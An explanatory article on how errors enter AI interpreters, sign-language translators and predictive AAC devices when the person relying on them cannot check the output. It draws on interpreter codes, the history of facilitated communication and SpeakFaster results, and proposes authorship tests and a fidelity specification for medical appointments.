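# Overseeing AI Interpreters and Communication Aids When the User Cannot Check the Output

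## Who can check the output, and where errors enter

Speech-generating devices, sign-language translators and AI interpreters convey a person's meaning when the person cannot speak, cannot hear, or does not share the other person's language. Someone who dictates a text message can read it before sending it, but a father who needs his phone to translate his Urdu into English for a doctor cannot check the translation, because he does not know English. Judging whether such a system is safe therefore starts with identifying who in the exchange could notice a mistake.

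Three parties take part. The principal, or user, is the person on whose behalf the system speaks, signs, writes or listens. The intermediary is the human or AI system that carries the message. The conversation partner is the person the user is communicating with, such as a clinician, official, teacher or friend.

Some of these systems are in wider daily use than others. People who cannot rely on speech use augmentative and alternative communication (AAC), which includes devices that speak aloud what the user selects by touch, switch or eye movement. Many AAC devices predict the next letter or word, and Frisch, Wade and colleagues (2026), in *It's Complicated*, see the real promise of large language models in predicting whole sentences. AI interpreters for spoken language are already sold commercially. Ding (2026), in *Machine interpreting competitiveness*, tested five, including those built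 into Tencent Meeting and Microsoft Teams. Haynes (2026), in *AI and Language Access in Health Care*, found that health organisations in California were trying AI interpreting for routine administrative conversations, and machine translation for reminders, education materials and discharge notes, to support human linguists.

Sign-language systems turn video of signing into text, or text into a signing avatar, but their performance is still limited. In *Machine Translation for Sign Languages*, Mercanoglu Sincan, Pelykh and colleagues (2026) say these systems might be suitable for transport announcements and pre-recorded information if deaf experts verify the quality, but should not replace registered interpreters in health consultations and legal interviews. Researchers are also building services that answer spoken questions aloud for people who cannot read.

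### Four situations

*Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation* (2022) points out that people usually turn to machine translation because they are not fluent in one of the two languages involved. A source-side user knows the original message but cannot understand the translation, while a target-side user receives the translation but cannot understand the original.

The Urdu-speaking father is a source-side user when he talks. In 2023, Brandenberger, Stedman and colleagues staged such a visit using Google Translate, with a professional interpreter playing the caregiver (*Using artificial intelligence based language interpretation in non-urgent paediatric emergency consultations*, 2025). The caregiver said that the child would normally have had two or three extra diapers, and the English output gave a figure between one and 2000. The Urdu transcript on the screen was correct, so the speaker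 had no sign of the error. A clinician would question 2000 diapers, but would probably have written down a more plausible wrong figure, such as twelve.

A patient who takes home a translated discharge sheet is a target-side user. Haynes cites earlier research in which "take with food" was translated as an instruction to eat the medicine as food. The patient can judge only whether the sheet makes sense. The clinician who wrote the English cannot read the translation and is not there when the patient reads it. In a two-way conversation, each person is a source-side user when speaking and a target-side user when listening.

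An AAC user may understand every word of the output and still let an error stand because correcting it would take too long. *One Does Not Simply 'Mm-hmm'* (2025) reports that most AAC users produce 12 to 18 words a minute, against 125 to 185 for typical speakers, and Frisch and colleagues cite rates as low as two. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026) describes users who accept less control over their wording in order to make a humorous comment on time. In *Design Probes for AI-Driven AAC* (2025), a participant with aphasia, a language impairment that follows brain damage, said that a group will not stop and wait but will "just go on to the next one". Listeners hear the finished sentence but not the wording the user would have preferred, and Frisch and colleagues warn that they may wrongly suppose the AI is choosing the content.

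Other users cannot perceive the confirmation. Someone who cannot read cannot use a screen that asks "Is this what you said?", and a Deaf signer cannot use a spoken playback. In one example from *VākQA* (2026), a test set of spoken questions in Telugu, speech recognition replaced the word for ringworm with an unrelated word that sounds similar, and the system answered "heat" when the correct answer was "fungus". A user who can read could have caught the wrong word on a transcript, but one who cannot has only the odd answer to go by, and there is no human partner to question it.

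A signer whose phone voices their signing at a shop counter also cannot check what the shop assistant hears. The shop assistant can question a request that makes no sense, but has no reason to question a mistranslation that sounds plausible. Deaf participants in *Customizing Generated Signs and Voices of AI Avatars* (2024) already knew this problem from conversations with hearing people in which both sides realised late that they had been talking about different things.

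### The types of error

*The Effect of Language Barrier and Non-professional Interpreters* defines three basic errors in interpreting. An omission leaves out a word or phrase, an addition puts one in, and a mistranslation (here, a substitution) replaces the right one with a wrong one. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) scripted errors of each type for a human interpreter to make in simulated consultations. The interpreter left out a doctor's warning about a steroid cream, "Don't use it more than 10 days", added "a little lemon" to advice about honey for a cough, and changed Tylenol every six hours to every four.

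A reversal error reverses the meaning of a statement, usually by dropping or adding a "not". A wrong-speaker error attributes one person's words to another. Ding recorded both errors in one exchange. A guest said "thank you for having me", the host replied "Not at all", and the system merged the two turns into a single Chinese sentence that thanked the host for not having the guest attend.

A tone error changes the manner of a message but keeps its content, as when Google Translate put everyone on informal, first-name terms in the staged emergency visits. Manner and content can be hard to separate, though. In a dementia assessment described in *I Know Hyena. Do you Know Hyena?*, the clinician asked, "Have you lost interest in your looks?" The human interpreter instead stated that the patient no longer cared about their looks, and the patient said no. Because "no" also answers the original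 question, the clinician had no reason to suspect an error.

### One sentence through the chain

Haynes describes the usual AI interpreter as software that converts speech to text, translates the text, and converts the result back into speech. Something must also capture the message first, and a language model may rewrite or expand it along the way. Suppose a doctor says in English, "Do not stop the tablets before Friday", to a patient who will hear it in another language or see it in sign language.

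Capture can fail before language processing begins. If the microphone turns on late and misses two words, the message becomes "Stop the tablets before Friday". The doctor could see this on an English transcript, if the device shows one and the doctor looks. The equivalent error for an AAC user composing the same sentence is a mistaken touch or glance that selects the wrong word, and for a signer it is a head or hand outside the camera's view.

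Recognition turns the signal into words and also decides where sentences end. Suppose a doctor says, "Do not stop the tablets before Friday. Call me if you feel sick." A misplaced full stop turns this into "Do not stop the tablets. Before Friday, call me if you feel sick." The words are the same, but the instruction about the tablets now has no end date. The doctor could catch this error, but only by reading the punctuation.

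Ding's two raters checked each system's major errors against the displayed transcript. For a prepared speech, they attributed between 62.5% and 87.9% of these errors to speech recognition, depending on the system. For an unscripted interview, they attributed 94.4% to recognition for one of the weakest systems and 18.2% for the strongest. A speaker checking the transcript would not have seen the strongest system's other major errors. Each condition used one recording, translated only from English to Chinese.

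Errors can also enter at the next stage, rewriting or prediction, in products that include it. An order to keep taking tablets until at least Friday could become advice ("Try to stay on the tablets until Friday") or permission to stop ("You can stop the tablets on Friday"). The doctor would see the change only if the device displayed the rewritten English. *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists* reports a similar real case, in which a language model changed "No suicidality" into a statement that the patient expressed no suicidal thoughts, which leaves out intentions and behaviour. Briva-Iglesias (2026), in *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare*, warns that a tool people take for a translator may begin to summarise or simplify without their fully noticing.

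Errors made at the translation stage don't show up in the English transcript. "Tablets" might be translated as tablet computers, and the patient would probably ask about it. Four of Ding's five systems similarly chose the wrong sense of "march", translating it as the month when it meant steady progress. But if "before Friday" became "before Thursday", nobody present would have reason to doubt it. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, found that six open models preserved negation almost perfectly when they translated clean written sentences. This is weak evidence about noisy speech, but it suggests checking the microphone and the recogniser first when a "not" is missing.

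The last stage is speech or signing. Sign languages carry part of their grammar in non-manual markers, which are facial expressions, mouth shapes and movements of the head or body. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues note that a headshake can express negation with no manual sign for "not", and that raised eyebrows can mark a yes/no question. Suppose a doctor says not to stop the tablets before Friday. If an avatar relied on a headshake for the "not" and failed to show it, the patient would be told to stop them before Friday. The instruction would seem clear to the patient, and the signing would look fluent to a doctor who does not sign.

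In the staged emergency visits, speakers with a transcript in their own language caught every error that came from misrecognised words or garbled syntax in what they had said, but they could not catch errors that arose afterwards. Of 89 misinterpreted paragraphs across five languages, 34 went unnoticed, including 2 of 15 in French and 12 of 17 in Mandarin. The speakers were interpreters and bilingual clinicians whose task was to look for mistakes, so a tired parent would probably have missed more. The software dates from early 2023, and a current system may have a different balance of the two kinds of error.

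### Why fluent output hides errors

Clumsy wording can alert users that a translation may be wrong, and better systems remove that warning. *Fluency Over Adequacy* (Martindale and Carpuat, 2018) reports an early pilot study in which participants saw flawed translations mixed in with good ones. They reacted strongly to awkward wording and were much less concerned about wrong meaning.

Ding's comparison shows why this matters more for machines than for people. On one prepared text, the strongest system and the eight best human interpreters reached similar overall scores but made different kinds of errors. The system made four major errors of meaning and no minor omissions, while the interpreters averaged 1.2 major errors and 5.9 minor omissions. A distortion is riskier than a missing detail because it gives the listener false information, and nothing in the output marks it as wrong. In the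 interview, one system took a company's "engineering leads" for "engineering leaks" and produced a Chinese sentence about leaked engineering information that included a question about who did it. Ding did not test real listeners, so the difference in risk is an inference from the errors.

Records can hide errors in the same way. Rabotin and colleagues ran their simulated consultations through two AI note-takers. Of the 20 planted interpreter errors, one note-taker carried 11 into its clinical notes and the other carried 12. Some of the errors that did not carry over are arguably more worrying. In one case, the interpreter told the patient to take Tylenol every four hours, but both notes recorded what the doctor had said, which was every six. The patient would have gone home with the wrong instruction, and anyone auditing the chart would have found it correct.

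### Why a check must be independent

Where neither person can check, a second AI model looks like the obvious remedy. It helps only if it goes wrong on different messages. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judged the same factual claims, and used the term "false agreement" for cases in which both accept a false one. If p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates on false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate of false agreement is

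FA = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models err on 10% and 5% of false claims, and their errors are independent, both err on 0.5% of those claims. If the better model errs only where the other does, both err on 5%, ten times as many, though neither model is less accurate than before. At a correlation of 0.25, about what the study measured between models' answers, the formula gives roughly 2.1%.

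A checker from another developer can still share the interpreter's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more of their errors when they come from the same developer, but also when they are individually accurate. Gorbett and colleagues read verdicts from models' internal activations and found that pairing different model families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. False agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with a second way of reading the activations. The models judged true-or-false claims rather than translations, so the figures apply to interpreters only by analogy.

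In *INVAR-Agri*, Oksanen (2026) trained a small model on one manufacturer's farm-machinery manuals to do back-translation, which translates an output back into the original language for comparison. He then planted errors in manuals the model had not seen. One Estonian sentence was changed to say that used oil "should" be collected, where the English had "must". The trained model translated it back as "must", because such manuals normally say that, and so hid the error. Across 24 languages, the share of weakened obligations still visible in the back-translation fell from 94% before training to 30% after it, while standard quality scores rose. A simple rule that compared numbers and units caught every planted number and unit error, but it also flagged 38% of harmless edits. This was a proof of concept with a small model, but the mechanism would apply to any checker that has learned the patterns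 typical of the text it checks.

A useful check relies on a source other than the intermediary: the speaker's knowledge of what they meant, the listener's account of what they understood, a qualified interpreter who heard the original, or a fixed rule about numbers. Which of these are available depends on the principal's situation.

| Situation | What the principal can check | What the conversation partner can check | What can pass both |
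|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot understand the output (source-side) | A transcript of their own words, if they can read it | Whether the output makes sense in context | A plausible mistranslation |
| Cannot see or understand the original (target-side) | Whether the message fits what they already know | A transcript of their own words, before translation | A plausible mistranslation, or a missing warning |
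| Understands the output, but correction is too slow or tiring | The wording, at a cost in time and effort | Whether the message fits, by waiting and asking | A near-miss that the principal lets stand |
| Cannot perceive the confirmation | Only a confirmation in another form, such as speech for a non-reader or text for a Deaf user who reads | Whether the request or reply makes sense | A sensible message that the principal never gave |

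## Deciding what counts as a faithful message

Checking a message requires knowing what it was supposed to preserve. The deployer (whoever puts the system into use) can ask it to preserve the principal's exact words, their meaning, their effect on the listener, or the principal's style. A message can preserve some of these but not others.

Suppose a nurse offers a flu injection to a woman who uses a speech-generating device, and the woman types "no jab today ta". The device could speak this as typed, which keeps her words and style, but a nurse who doesn't know her may find it curt. A language model could expand it to "No, thank you, I don't want the injection today", which keeps the meaning but loses the style. It could also produce "I'd rather not have the injection today, if that's all right." The nurse will probably like that better, but it turns a refusal into a request. Or the model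 could imitate her style with "No jab today, ta, I've had enough of needles." That may sound more like her than the other expansions, but it adds a reason she didn't give.

The standard also determines which errors a test will find. Frisch and colleagues propose, as one way to measure AI-assisted messages, checking whether the message got the task done. The polite version passes that test if the nurse puts the needle away, but the woman, if asked, might say it wasn't what she meant.

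A translation cannot preserve the exact words of a whole sentence, and translating word for word could turn "jab", meaning a vaccination, into a punch. The translation still has to preserve names, doses, dates and negations.

The same person may want different standards on different occasions. Gavin Clifton, an author who uses AAC, describes this in Communication Matters' *When the Conversation Doesn't Wait* (2026). In conversation he lets an AI tool turn a few keywords into banter, because a joke that arrives late is no longer his joke. In his songwriting group, the members use eye-gaze and switch devices but no generative tools, and they spend as long on a song as it needs. He wants to decide which approach suits the moment, "rather than my disability deciding it for me".

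A sensible default is to protect meaning first, keep the exact wording of anything a decision depends on, and leave effect and style to the user. Meaning needs active protection. Zisk and Niemeijer (2025), in *Let's Look Before We Leap*, a handout from the AAC company AssistiveWare, point out that language models produce statistically likely text, while AAC users often want to say unlikely things.

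### What interpreters' codes require

Human interpreters settled on a similar answer some time ago. *National Standards of Practice for Interpreters in Health Care*, published in 2005 by the US National Council on Interpreting in Health Care, forbids adding, omitting or substituting anything. Interpreters must convey everything the speaker says, even if it seems redundant, irrelevant or rude. But the council asks for the "content and spirit" of the message in its cultural context, so interpreters must preserve meaning and tone rather than exact words.

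The council has since drafted a revised code. In the draft, NCIHC's *Accuracy and Completeness* asks interpreters to carry over formality, tone of voice and visible expression. They should ask about terms they don't know and words they didn't hear, watch for their own errors, and decide when and how to correct them. They should also keep their opinions out of the interpretation, even when they disagree with the message.

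Sign-language interpreters in the United States work under the Registry of Interpreters for the Deaf's (RID) *Code of Professional Conduct*. It calls for interpreters to convey the content and spirit of the message, correct errors promptly and discreetly, and refrain from giving advice or personal opinions. KCDHH's *Code of Professional Conduct for Interpreters*, a page from the Kansas state commission for deaf people, lists the code's seven tenets. One requires interpreters to have the skills and knowledge that the specific situation calls for. Applied to software, this tenet would rule out approving a system for a courtroom because it did well at a reception desk.

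By convention, interpreters speak in the first person. If a patient says that her chest hurts, the interpreter says "My chest hurts", not "She says her chest hurts". Interpreters who need to ask something themselves say "the interpreter would like to know", so that listeners can tell the patient's words from the interpreter's.

Asking questions is part of an interpreter's job. CHIA (2018), the California association of healthcare interpreters, describes a "message converter" role, which changes only the language, and a "message clarifier" role, in which the interpreter watches for words or concepts that might mislead. Software can take over much of the converting. The table below gives a judgement about how each duty divides.

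| Duty | What a deployer can give to software | What still needs a person's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Add nothing, omit nothing | Translating every turn, including rude and repeated ones | Deciding whether an unavoidable loss, such as a pun, matters here |
| Keep tone and formality | Following a setting, such as formal address | Hearing fear, sarcasm or a polite refusal |
| Speak in the first person | Doing so every time, with a different voice for the system's own remarks | Working out whose view it is when a relative answers |
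| Ask for clarification | Asking for a repeat when the sound is poor or a word has two common senses | Noticing that the listener has misunderstood a clear sentence |
| Correct one's own errors | Announcing a correction aloud instead of silently changing the transcript | Judging whether the listener has already acted on the error |
| Stay out of the content | Giving no advice, opinions or unrequested summaries | Acting when someone is in danger |

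Even human interpreters are not always expected to stay out of the content. CHIA expects interpreters who learn of suicidal intent, child abuse or domestic violence to tell the provider, in line with the law and the institution's policy. The draft national code, in NCIHC's *Principles and Standards*, includes advocacy when an interpreter perceives a danger of harm or injustice. A deployer who replaces the interpreter with software has to make someone else responsible for this reporting and advocacy.

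The revised code is harder to reduce to product settings. NCIHC's *Introduction to the Revised Code* calls for interpreters to judge each encounter by its likely outcome instead of following rigid rules. It separates technical skills, such as vocabulary and recall, from the social skills needed to manage a cross-cultural encounter. A vendor's claim that a product follows the code can therefore be true of the technical skills at most, and the law may require human review regardless.

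### Facilitated communication

All these duties assume that the message began with the principal. In facilitated communication, many sincere helpers were wrong about that.

In the original method, a facilitator holds and supports a non-speaking person's hand over a keyboard or letterboard while the person points to letters. Rosemary Crossley, an Australian educator, developed it in Melbourne in the 1970s, and Douglas Biklen of Syracuse University brought it to the United States around 1990. They held that many people with autism or severe disabilities could read and reason far better than anyone had supposed, and that difficulty controlling movement had hidden this. With a facilitator, people typed fluent sentences even though their schools had thought they couldn't read, and some typed accusations of sexual abuse against their families.

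Janyce Boynton, a speech therapist in Maine, facilitated accusations of this kind from a teenage student. Howard Shane, a speech pathologist, then showed the two of them different pictures and asked what the student saw. The typed answers matched what Boynton had seen. She gave up the method. Her paper *Confessions of a former facilitator* (2012) describes the harm it had done.

Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues (1993), in *An Experimental Assessment of Facilitated Communication*, ran a larger test with 12 people from an autism programme in New York State and nine of their facilitators. In one condition, only the disabled person saw a picture of a familiar object, and the facilitator helped them type its name. In another, both saw pictures, sometimes the same and sometimes different, and neither could see the other's. No participant named a picture that the facilitator had not seen. When the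 pictures differed, the only correct names typed were for the facilitator's picture.

Other researchers used message passing. The facilitator leaves the room, someone shows or tells the disabled person something, and the facilitator returns to help the person type it. This avoids screens and simultaneous pictures, and is closer to an ordinary conversation about one's day.

In *AI, Communication Aids and the Challenge of Authentic Authorship* (2025), Griffiths, Broomfield and colleagues conclude from a 2014 analysis of 11 cases and a systematic review of the same year that the author of messages produced through facilitated communication is overwhelmingly the facilitator. Hemsley and colleagues reviewed work from 2014 to 2018 and found no new evidence that the disabled person wrote the messages. Bodies including the American Psychological Association, the International Society for Augmentative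 and Alternative Communication and Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence advise against the technique or prohibit it.

Defenders replied that the tests were hostile. A person who has waited years for someone to believe in them may freeze when a stranger demands proof, and may have trouble finding the names of objects on request. This could explain wrong or missing answers, but not why the typed answer matched a picture that only the facilitator had seen.

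They also argued that people need practice with the test. Cardinal, Hanson and Wakeham (1996), in *Investigation of Authorship in Facilitated Communication*, gave 43 students repeated sessions in which they saw a word while the facilitator was away. Some students passed on some of the words, which the researchers attributed to practice. Mostert (2001) reviewed the controlled studies that favoured the technique and rejected their conclusions.

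A newer defence concerns a related method, in which an assistant holds up a letterboard without touching the speller. Jaswal, Wayne and Golino (2020), in *Eye-tracking Reveals Agency in Assisted Autistic Communication*, tracked the eyes of nine experienced users and found that they usually looked at a letter before pointing to it. This shows that the users aimed at the letters, but it doesn't show who chose them, because the assistants had heard the questions and could have known the answers. A message-passing test could determine who chose the letters.

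### The test of authorship

The general test is to change something that only the user knows, keep everything else the same, and see whether the message changes with it. Let U be what only the user knows, H everything the helper has to go on, and M the message. The comparison is between

P(M | U = u₁, H = h) and P(M | U = u₂, H = h).

If the two are equal for every u₁ and u₂ in the test, the message carries no information about what the user knew. If M changes with H while U stays fixed, the helper is supplying the content. The test does not depend on how fluent the message is or whether the helper is sincere.

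Passing shows that information got from the user into the message, but not that every word is the user's or that the tone is right. The woman who declined the flu injection would pass with any of the four versions, since each follows from her decision.

### The 2025 debate about language models

Griffiths and colleagues argue that some uses of language models in speech devices resemble facilitated communication, with the model, or whoever writes its prompts, in the facilitator's place. In one of two cases they simulated with ChatGPT, the model answered a friend's remarks about rain and a pub crawl without any input from a user. The replies were friendly and plausible but did not reflect any particular person's views on rain or pubs.

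In the other case, they gave the model a few facts about a user who lives in Mansfield and likes Marvel comics and Manchester City football club. Each time they typed "next", it produced another piece of small talk, such as an offer to discuss how well the team was playing. A real user might hold all these opinions, but a relative or therapist could also have entered them as guesses, and the conversation partner couldn't tell the difference.

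Griffiths and colleagues don't claim that every device with a language model works like this. They distinguish users who understand a message and choose it or help build it from users who don't understand what the device is producing. The comparison fits automatic replies closely, but it fits much less well when a literate adult reads four suggestions and picks one, because that user can also refuse all four.

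When a user picks one of four suggested sentences, the choice carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information, and the rest of the content comes from the model and the conversation. That alone does not make the sentence inauthentic, since a plain "yes" or "no" carries at most one bit. The problem arises when the sentence the user wanted is not among the four and writing it would take too long.

Someone may also narrow the options before the user sees them. *Helping or Homogenizing?* (2025) studied trainee speech-language pathologists who used generative AI to program AAC displays. It reports that the trainees became more efficient and confident, but also relied too heavily on the AI and gave users more uniform things to say.

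Children raise a separate difficulty because, as Griffiths and colleagues point out, a child who is still learning language may have no finished thought for the device to express. Adults ask questions, point at photographs and build the story with the child, so the message has more than one author and nobody is being deceived. A model that immediately supplies an adult sentence could deprive the child of that practice. Zisk and Niemeijer add that checking a model's text requires reading and editing skills that people can skip when they use the model.

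The opposing worry is that talk of authorship will make people doubt AAC users who already compose their own messages. For *I did not know people talk without thinking about it*, Beneteau, Curtis and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine adults who use speech-generating devices, none of whom used AI to produce their messages. After major speeches, people had asked one of them, John, how the "so called machine" knew what to say. Bank agents had hung up on another, Kadeem, because they mistook his synthetic voice for an AI.

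Zisk and Niemeijer separate actual inauthenticity, where the model changes or invents content, from presumed inauthenticity, where listeners assume that it did. Reducing one can increase the other. An "AI-assisted" label might warn listeners about invented content, but it might also lead them to ignore a user who had chosen every word. Beneteau and colleagues want listeners to be able to tell AI-generated speech from a person's own words spoken by a machine, which is harder when one sentence contains both.

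The suspicion is also older than language models. In *Expressing Authentic Voice within Co-Creative AI Partnerships*, Pease and Griffiths (2026) recall early complaints that word prediction was putting words in people's mouths. They regard authorship in AAC as an open question and call for measures of whether users feel they have expressed themselves.

Testing the device instead of the person can address both worries. Nobody should have to pass an authorship test before a doctor or a bank will listen to them. It is reasonable to ask a manufacturer or clinic that wants to turn on sentence prediction to show that messages still reflect what users know.

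### Running the test on a predictive device

The design below is a proposal, not an established protocol. It adapts the picture tests to a device that predicts whole sentences. The participants are literate AAC users who have agreed to help evaluate the device.

Each participant sees a card describing a weekend. The conversation partner can't see the card, and the device has no access to it through its camera, microphone or stored profile. The partner asks, "What did you do on Saturday?" Half the cards describe something likely given the profile, such as watching Manchester City, and the rest describe something unlikely, such as leaving the match early to look for a lost tortoise. The question and profile stay the same, so only the participant's knowledge varies.

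Participants answer some cards with sentence prediction on and a comparable set with it off, in mixed order. The evaluator records the first message spoken, the corrections, the time taken and the suggestions offered. A judge who has not seen the participant's card or screen then matches each message to one of four cards. A judge who guessed would be right 25% of the time on average, and would match ten or more of 20 messages correctly about 1.4% of the time.

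The comparison with prediction off addresses the old objection about hostile tests. Nerves, tiredness and trouble finding words should affect both conditions, so a drop that appears only when prediction is on suggests that the device is the cause.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge correctly matches 19 of 20 ordinary cards and 18 of 20 unlikely ones with prediction off, and 20 and 11 with it on. The overall score falls only from 37 to 31 out of 40, but nine of the 20 unlikely messages are now wrong. If seven of those nine messages describe an ordinary football match, the device has replaced the user's information with its own predictions, as the facilitators did with their expectations.

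An evaluator should also run the device with random selections and no user. If judges still match the ordinary cards, those matches are weak evidence that the user wrote the messages, and the evaluator has to rely on the unlikely cards. As a related safeguard in AAC studies, Frisch and colleagues recommend having participants copy phrases with rare words or write text they expect to be difficult for the system.

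The cards supply the content, so the test can't show whether the device conveys opinions, humour or thoughts that form during a conversation. Frisch and colleagues call measuring intent a significant challenge, and suggest that users review their own logs over time and rate both accuracy and how much control they kept. Someone could pass the card test and still dislike how the device makes them sound, so studies of predictive AAC in ordinary use have to cover that.

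### A fidelity specification for medical appointments

The following specification is an example for a literate adult who writes by eye gaze on a device that suggests sentences and attends hospital appointments without a helper. The thresholds are judgements that the user and clinic should agree on.

1. The device preserves meaning first. It keeps the user's exact wording for names, numbers, doses, dates, body parts, negatives, and any statement of consent or refusal.
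2. It adds no symptom, reason, feeling or degree of certainty that the user did not enter. "Pain bad night" may become "The pain is bad at night", but not "The pain keeps me awake at night".
3. It adds polite phrases only if the user has turned them on, and never to a refusal.
4. It speaks nothing until the user selects it. It does not answer the clinician automatically, however long the pause.
5. Suggestions may draw on the user's typing and the clinician's last question. They may draw on a stored profile only if the user has read and approved each fact in it.
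6. If the typed words have two likely meanings, the device shows both, along with a way to reject them and keep typing. "No tablets Monday" could mean that the user took none on Monday or wants none next Monday.
7. The device uses a separate voice for its own remarks, such as "She is still writing". A single selection says, "That was wrong, please wait", and the log keeps both the error and the correction.
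8. The clinic tells staff that the user chooses every message. Staff put questions to the user and confirm any consent or refusal with a second, plainly worded question.
9. Before use, the device passes the card test. On unlikely cards, messages match no more than one card in 20 less often than with prediction off.
10. The user also completes 60 trials of consent and refusal with no reversals. With none in 60, the true rate is probably below about 5% (three divided by 60, at 95% confidence), which is why staff still ask the second question. Sixty six-word messages take about 30 minutes at 12 words a minute and three hours at two, so slower users do them over several days.
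11. The clinic repeats both tests when the manufacturer changes the model, and turns sentence prediction off if the device fails either one. The user can turn it off at any time.

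## Keeping the user in charge of predicted speech in AAC devices

A device that suggests whole sentences has to predict the user's message before the user has finished entering it. The prediction depends partly on the input and partly on what people usually say. The more weight the device gives to what people usually say, the harder it is for the user to say something unusual.

### Prediction as inference

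Let x be what the user has entered so far, and s a sentence the user might mean. Bayes' rule gives

P(s | x) ∝ P(x | s) × P(s).

P(s), called the prior, is how common the sentence s is. P(x | s) is how likely someone who meant s would be to enter the input x. Language models don't usually calculate the two separately, but any good predictor has to balance them.

Suppose a man who writes by eye gaze has entered "I'm ready for b", and the device has narrowed the ending to "bed" or "bingo". He nearly always means bed at this hour, so bed has a prior of 0.9 and bingo 0.1, but tonight he means bingo. His eye tracker is imprecise, and each further selection he makes has a probability of 0.6 if he means bingo and 0.2 if he means bed.

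After one selection, bed scores 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and bingo scores 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. Bed still leads by 75% to 25%, although the selection fitted bingo three times better. After two selections they tie. Bingo takes the lead only after the third, by 75% to 25%.

The device is working correctly throughout. Putting bed first saves him effort on nine evenings out of ten but means extra effort on the tenth. Someone who often says unexpected things has to make that extra effort more often. If each selection fits the intended sentence three times better than its rival, a sentence that starts out 1,000 times less likely needs seven selections to overtake. If each selection fits 30 times better, it needs only three selections.

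Designers can also give the prior less weight. Frisch and colleagues suggest doing this automatically when a user starts making many corrections. In the example, taking the square root of the prior odds would cut the lead of "bed" from 9:1 to 3:1, and "bingo" would tie after one selection and lead after two. However, the device would take longer to settle on "bed" on ordinary evenings.

### The cost of saying no

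Retyping a ten-word sentence takes five minutes at two words a minute and 50 seconds at 12 words a minute. If the user saves that time by accepting a predicted sentence that is close to what they meant but not quite right, the device's log will show the same selection as if the sentence had been perfect.

Rejecting a prediction takes even more effort with some access methods. Frisch and colleagues give the example of Nomon, a system for people who operate a computer with a single switch, in which one choice can take several presses. They expect tired users to accept longer predictions more readily, and suggest that devices could offer more of them when users are tired. This would save effort, but it would also show users the longest predictions when they are least able to check them. Frisch and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested their proposals with AAC users.

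### SpeakFaster: one letter per word

*Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users* (Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of SpeakFaster, an early system of this kind from Google. The user types the first letter of each word, and a language model offers five full sentences. The letters "ishpitb" might produce "I saw him play in the bedroom".

If the right sentence is missing, the user can spell part of a word, such as "bedr", and get five new suggestions. When only one word is wrong, the user can select it and choose a replacement that starts with the same letter. As a last resort, the user can spell every word, so they can still produce any sentence.

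"I saw him play in the backyard" has the same initials as the bedroom sentence, so the model can use only its prior and the earlier conversation to choose between them. SpeakFaster also shortens a contraction to a single letter, so "I can take it today" and "I can't take it today" both become "ictit". A user who picks the wrong one says the opposite of what they meant, and can prevent this only by reading the options closely or spelling out "can't".

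In simulations, the intended sentence appeared among the five options about two-thirds of the time when the system had the earlier conversation and the first letter of each word. Without the conversation, that share roughly halved. But to use the conversation in daily life, a device has to listen to the other person, who may not want it to.

In their summary, Cai and colleagues report that SpeakFaster achieved a simulated 57% saving in motor actions over traditional predictive keyboards. Their detailed results show a smaller advantage. An ideal user saved 66% of keystrokes with SpeakFaster and 48% with Google's phone keyboard, so SpeakFaster needed about a third fewer actions.

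Two men with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that causes progressive paralysis, then used it with their eye trackers. The first practised for about four hours. His speed rose from 4.05 to 6.54 words a minute when he entered scripted lines. It rose from 4.37 to 6.38 when he composed his own replies, but there were too few replies to rule out chance. The second averaged 10.4 words a minute over 27 unscripted phrases, compared with 8.1 in six months of everyday typing. The reported gain of 29–60% comes from these results. The men saved 36% and 32% of keystrokes, about half the saving in the simulation, because real users mistype initials and miss the right option.

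Reading the suggestions also took time. The first man needed an average of 12.7 seconds to choose a sentence in the scripted dialogues and 21.2 seconds in the unscripted ones, while a keypress took him about four. He still saved time, because he normally took nearly 15 seconds to type a word and SpeakFaster's extra steps added only about five. Nineteen people without disabilities who typed on phones gained much less. On average, they were 13% faster with scripted lines and 10% slower when they wrote their own.

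A rough calculation shows how slow typists can save time even with poor suggestions. If typing a sentence takes T seconds, reading the options takes t, and the right one appears with probability q, the suggestions save time when qT is greater than t. Ten words at four words a minute take 150 seconds. If reading the options takes 21 seconds, the suggestions save time when the right one appears more than 14% of the time. A device could therefore do well on a speed test while offering the wrong sentences six times out of seven, provided the user always has the energy to reject them.

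### Richer input leaves less to guess

Unlike SpeakFaster, which gets one letter per word and fills in the rest, an experimental implant gets the user's attempt at every letter. Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis*, describe two participants, one with ALS and one with a spinal cord injury, who typed by trying to move their fingers. Each letter of an ordinary keyboard corresponds to a finger and a movement up, down or into a curl, according to Mass General Brigham's *Brain Computer Interface Enables Rapid Communication for Two People with Paralysis*. Electrodes in the motor cortex, which controls movement, detect the attempted movement, and software turns it into a letter.

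A simple language model that looks only at short runs of words still makes the final choice. One participant reached 110 characters, or 22 words, a minute with 1.6% of words wrong. The other reached 47 characters a minute, according to Nature Asia's *Developing a typing device for patients with paralysis* (2026). Calibration took as few as 30 sentences.

At 22 words a minute, the faster participant can retype a ten-word sentence in 27 seconds instead of five minutes, which makes it practical to reject a bad guess. The remaining error rate of 1.6% is about one word in 60, which can still matter if that word is "not". The implants require brain surgery and are available only in research, so they are not yet an alternative for most people who type by gaze.

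Implants that decode speech are faster, but they leave more for the user to check. In *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) followed a man with ALS who used such an implant at home for more than 3,800 hours. It turned his attempts to speak into text at an average of 56 words a minute. When he repeated sentences shown on a screen, the best version got more than 99% of words right.

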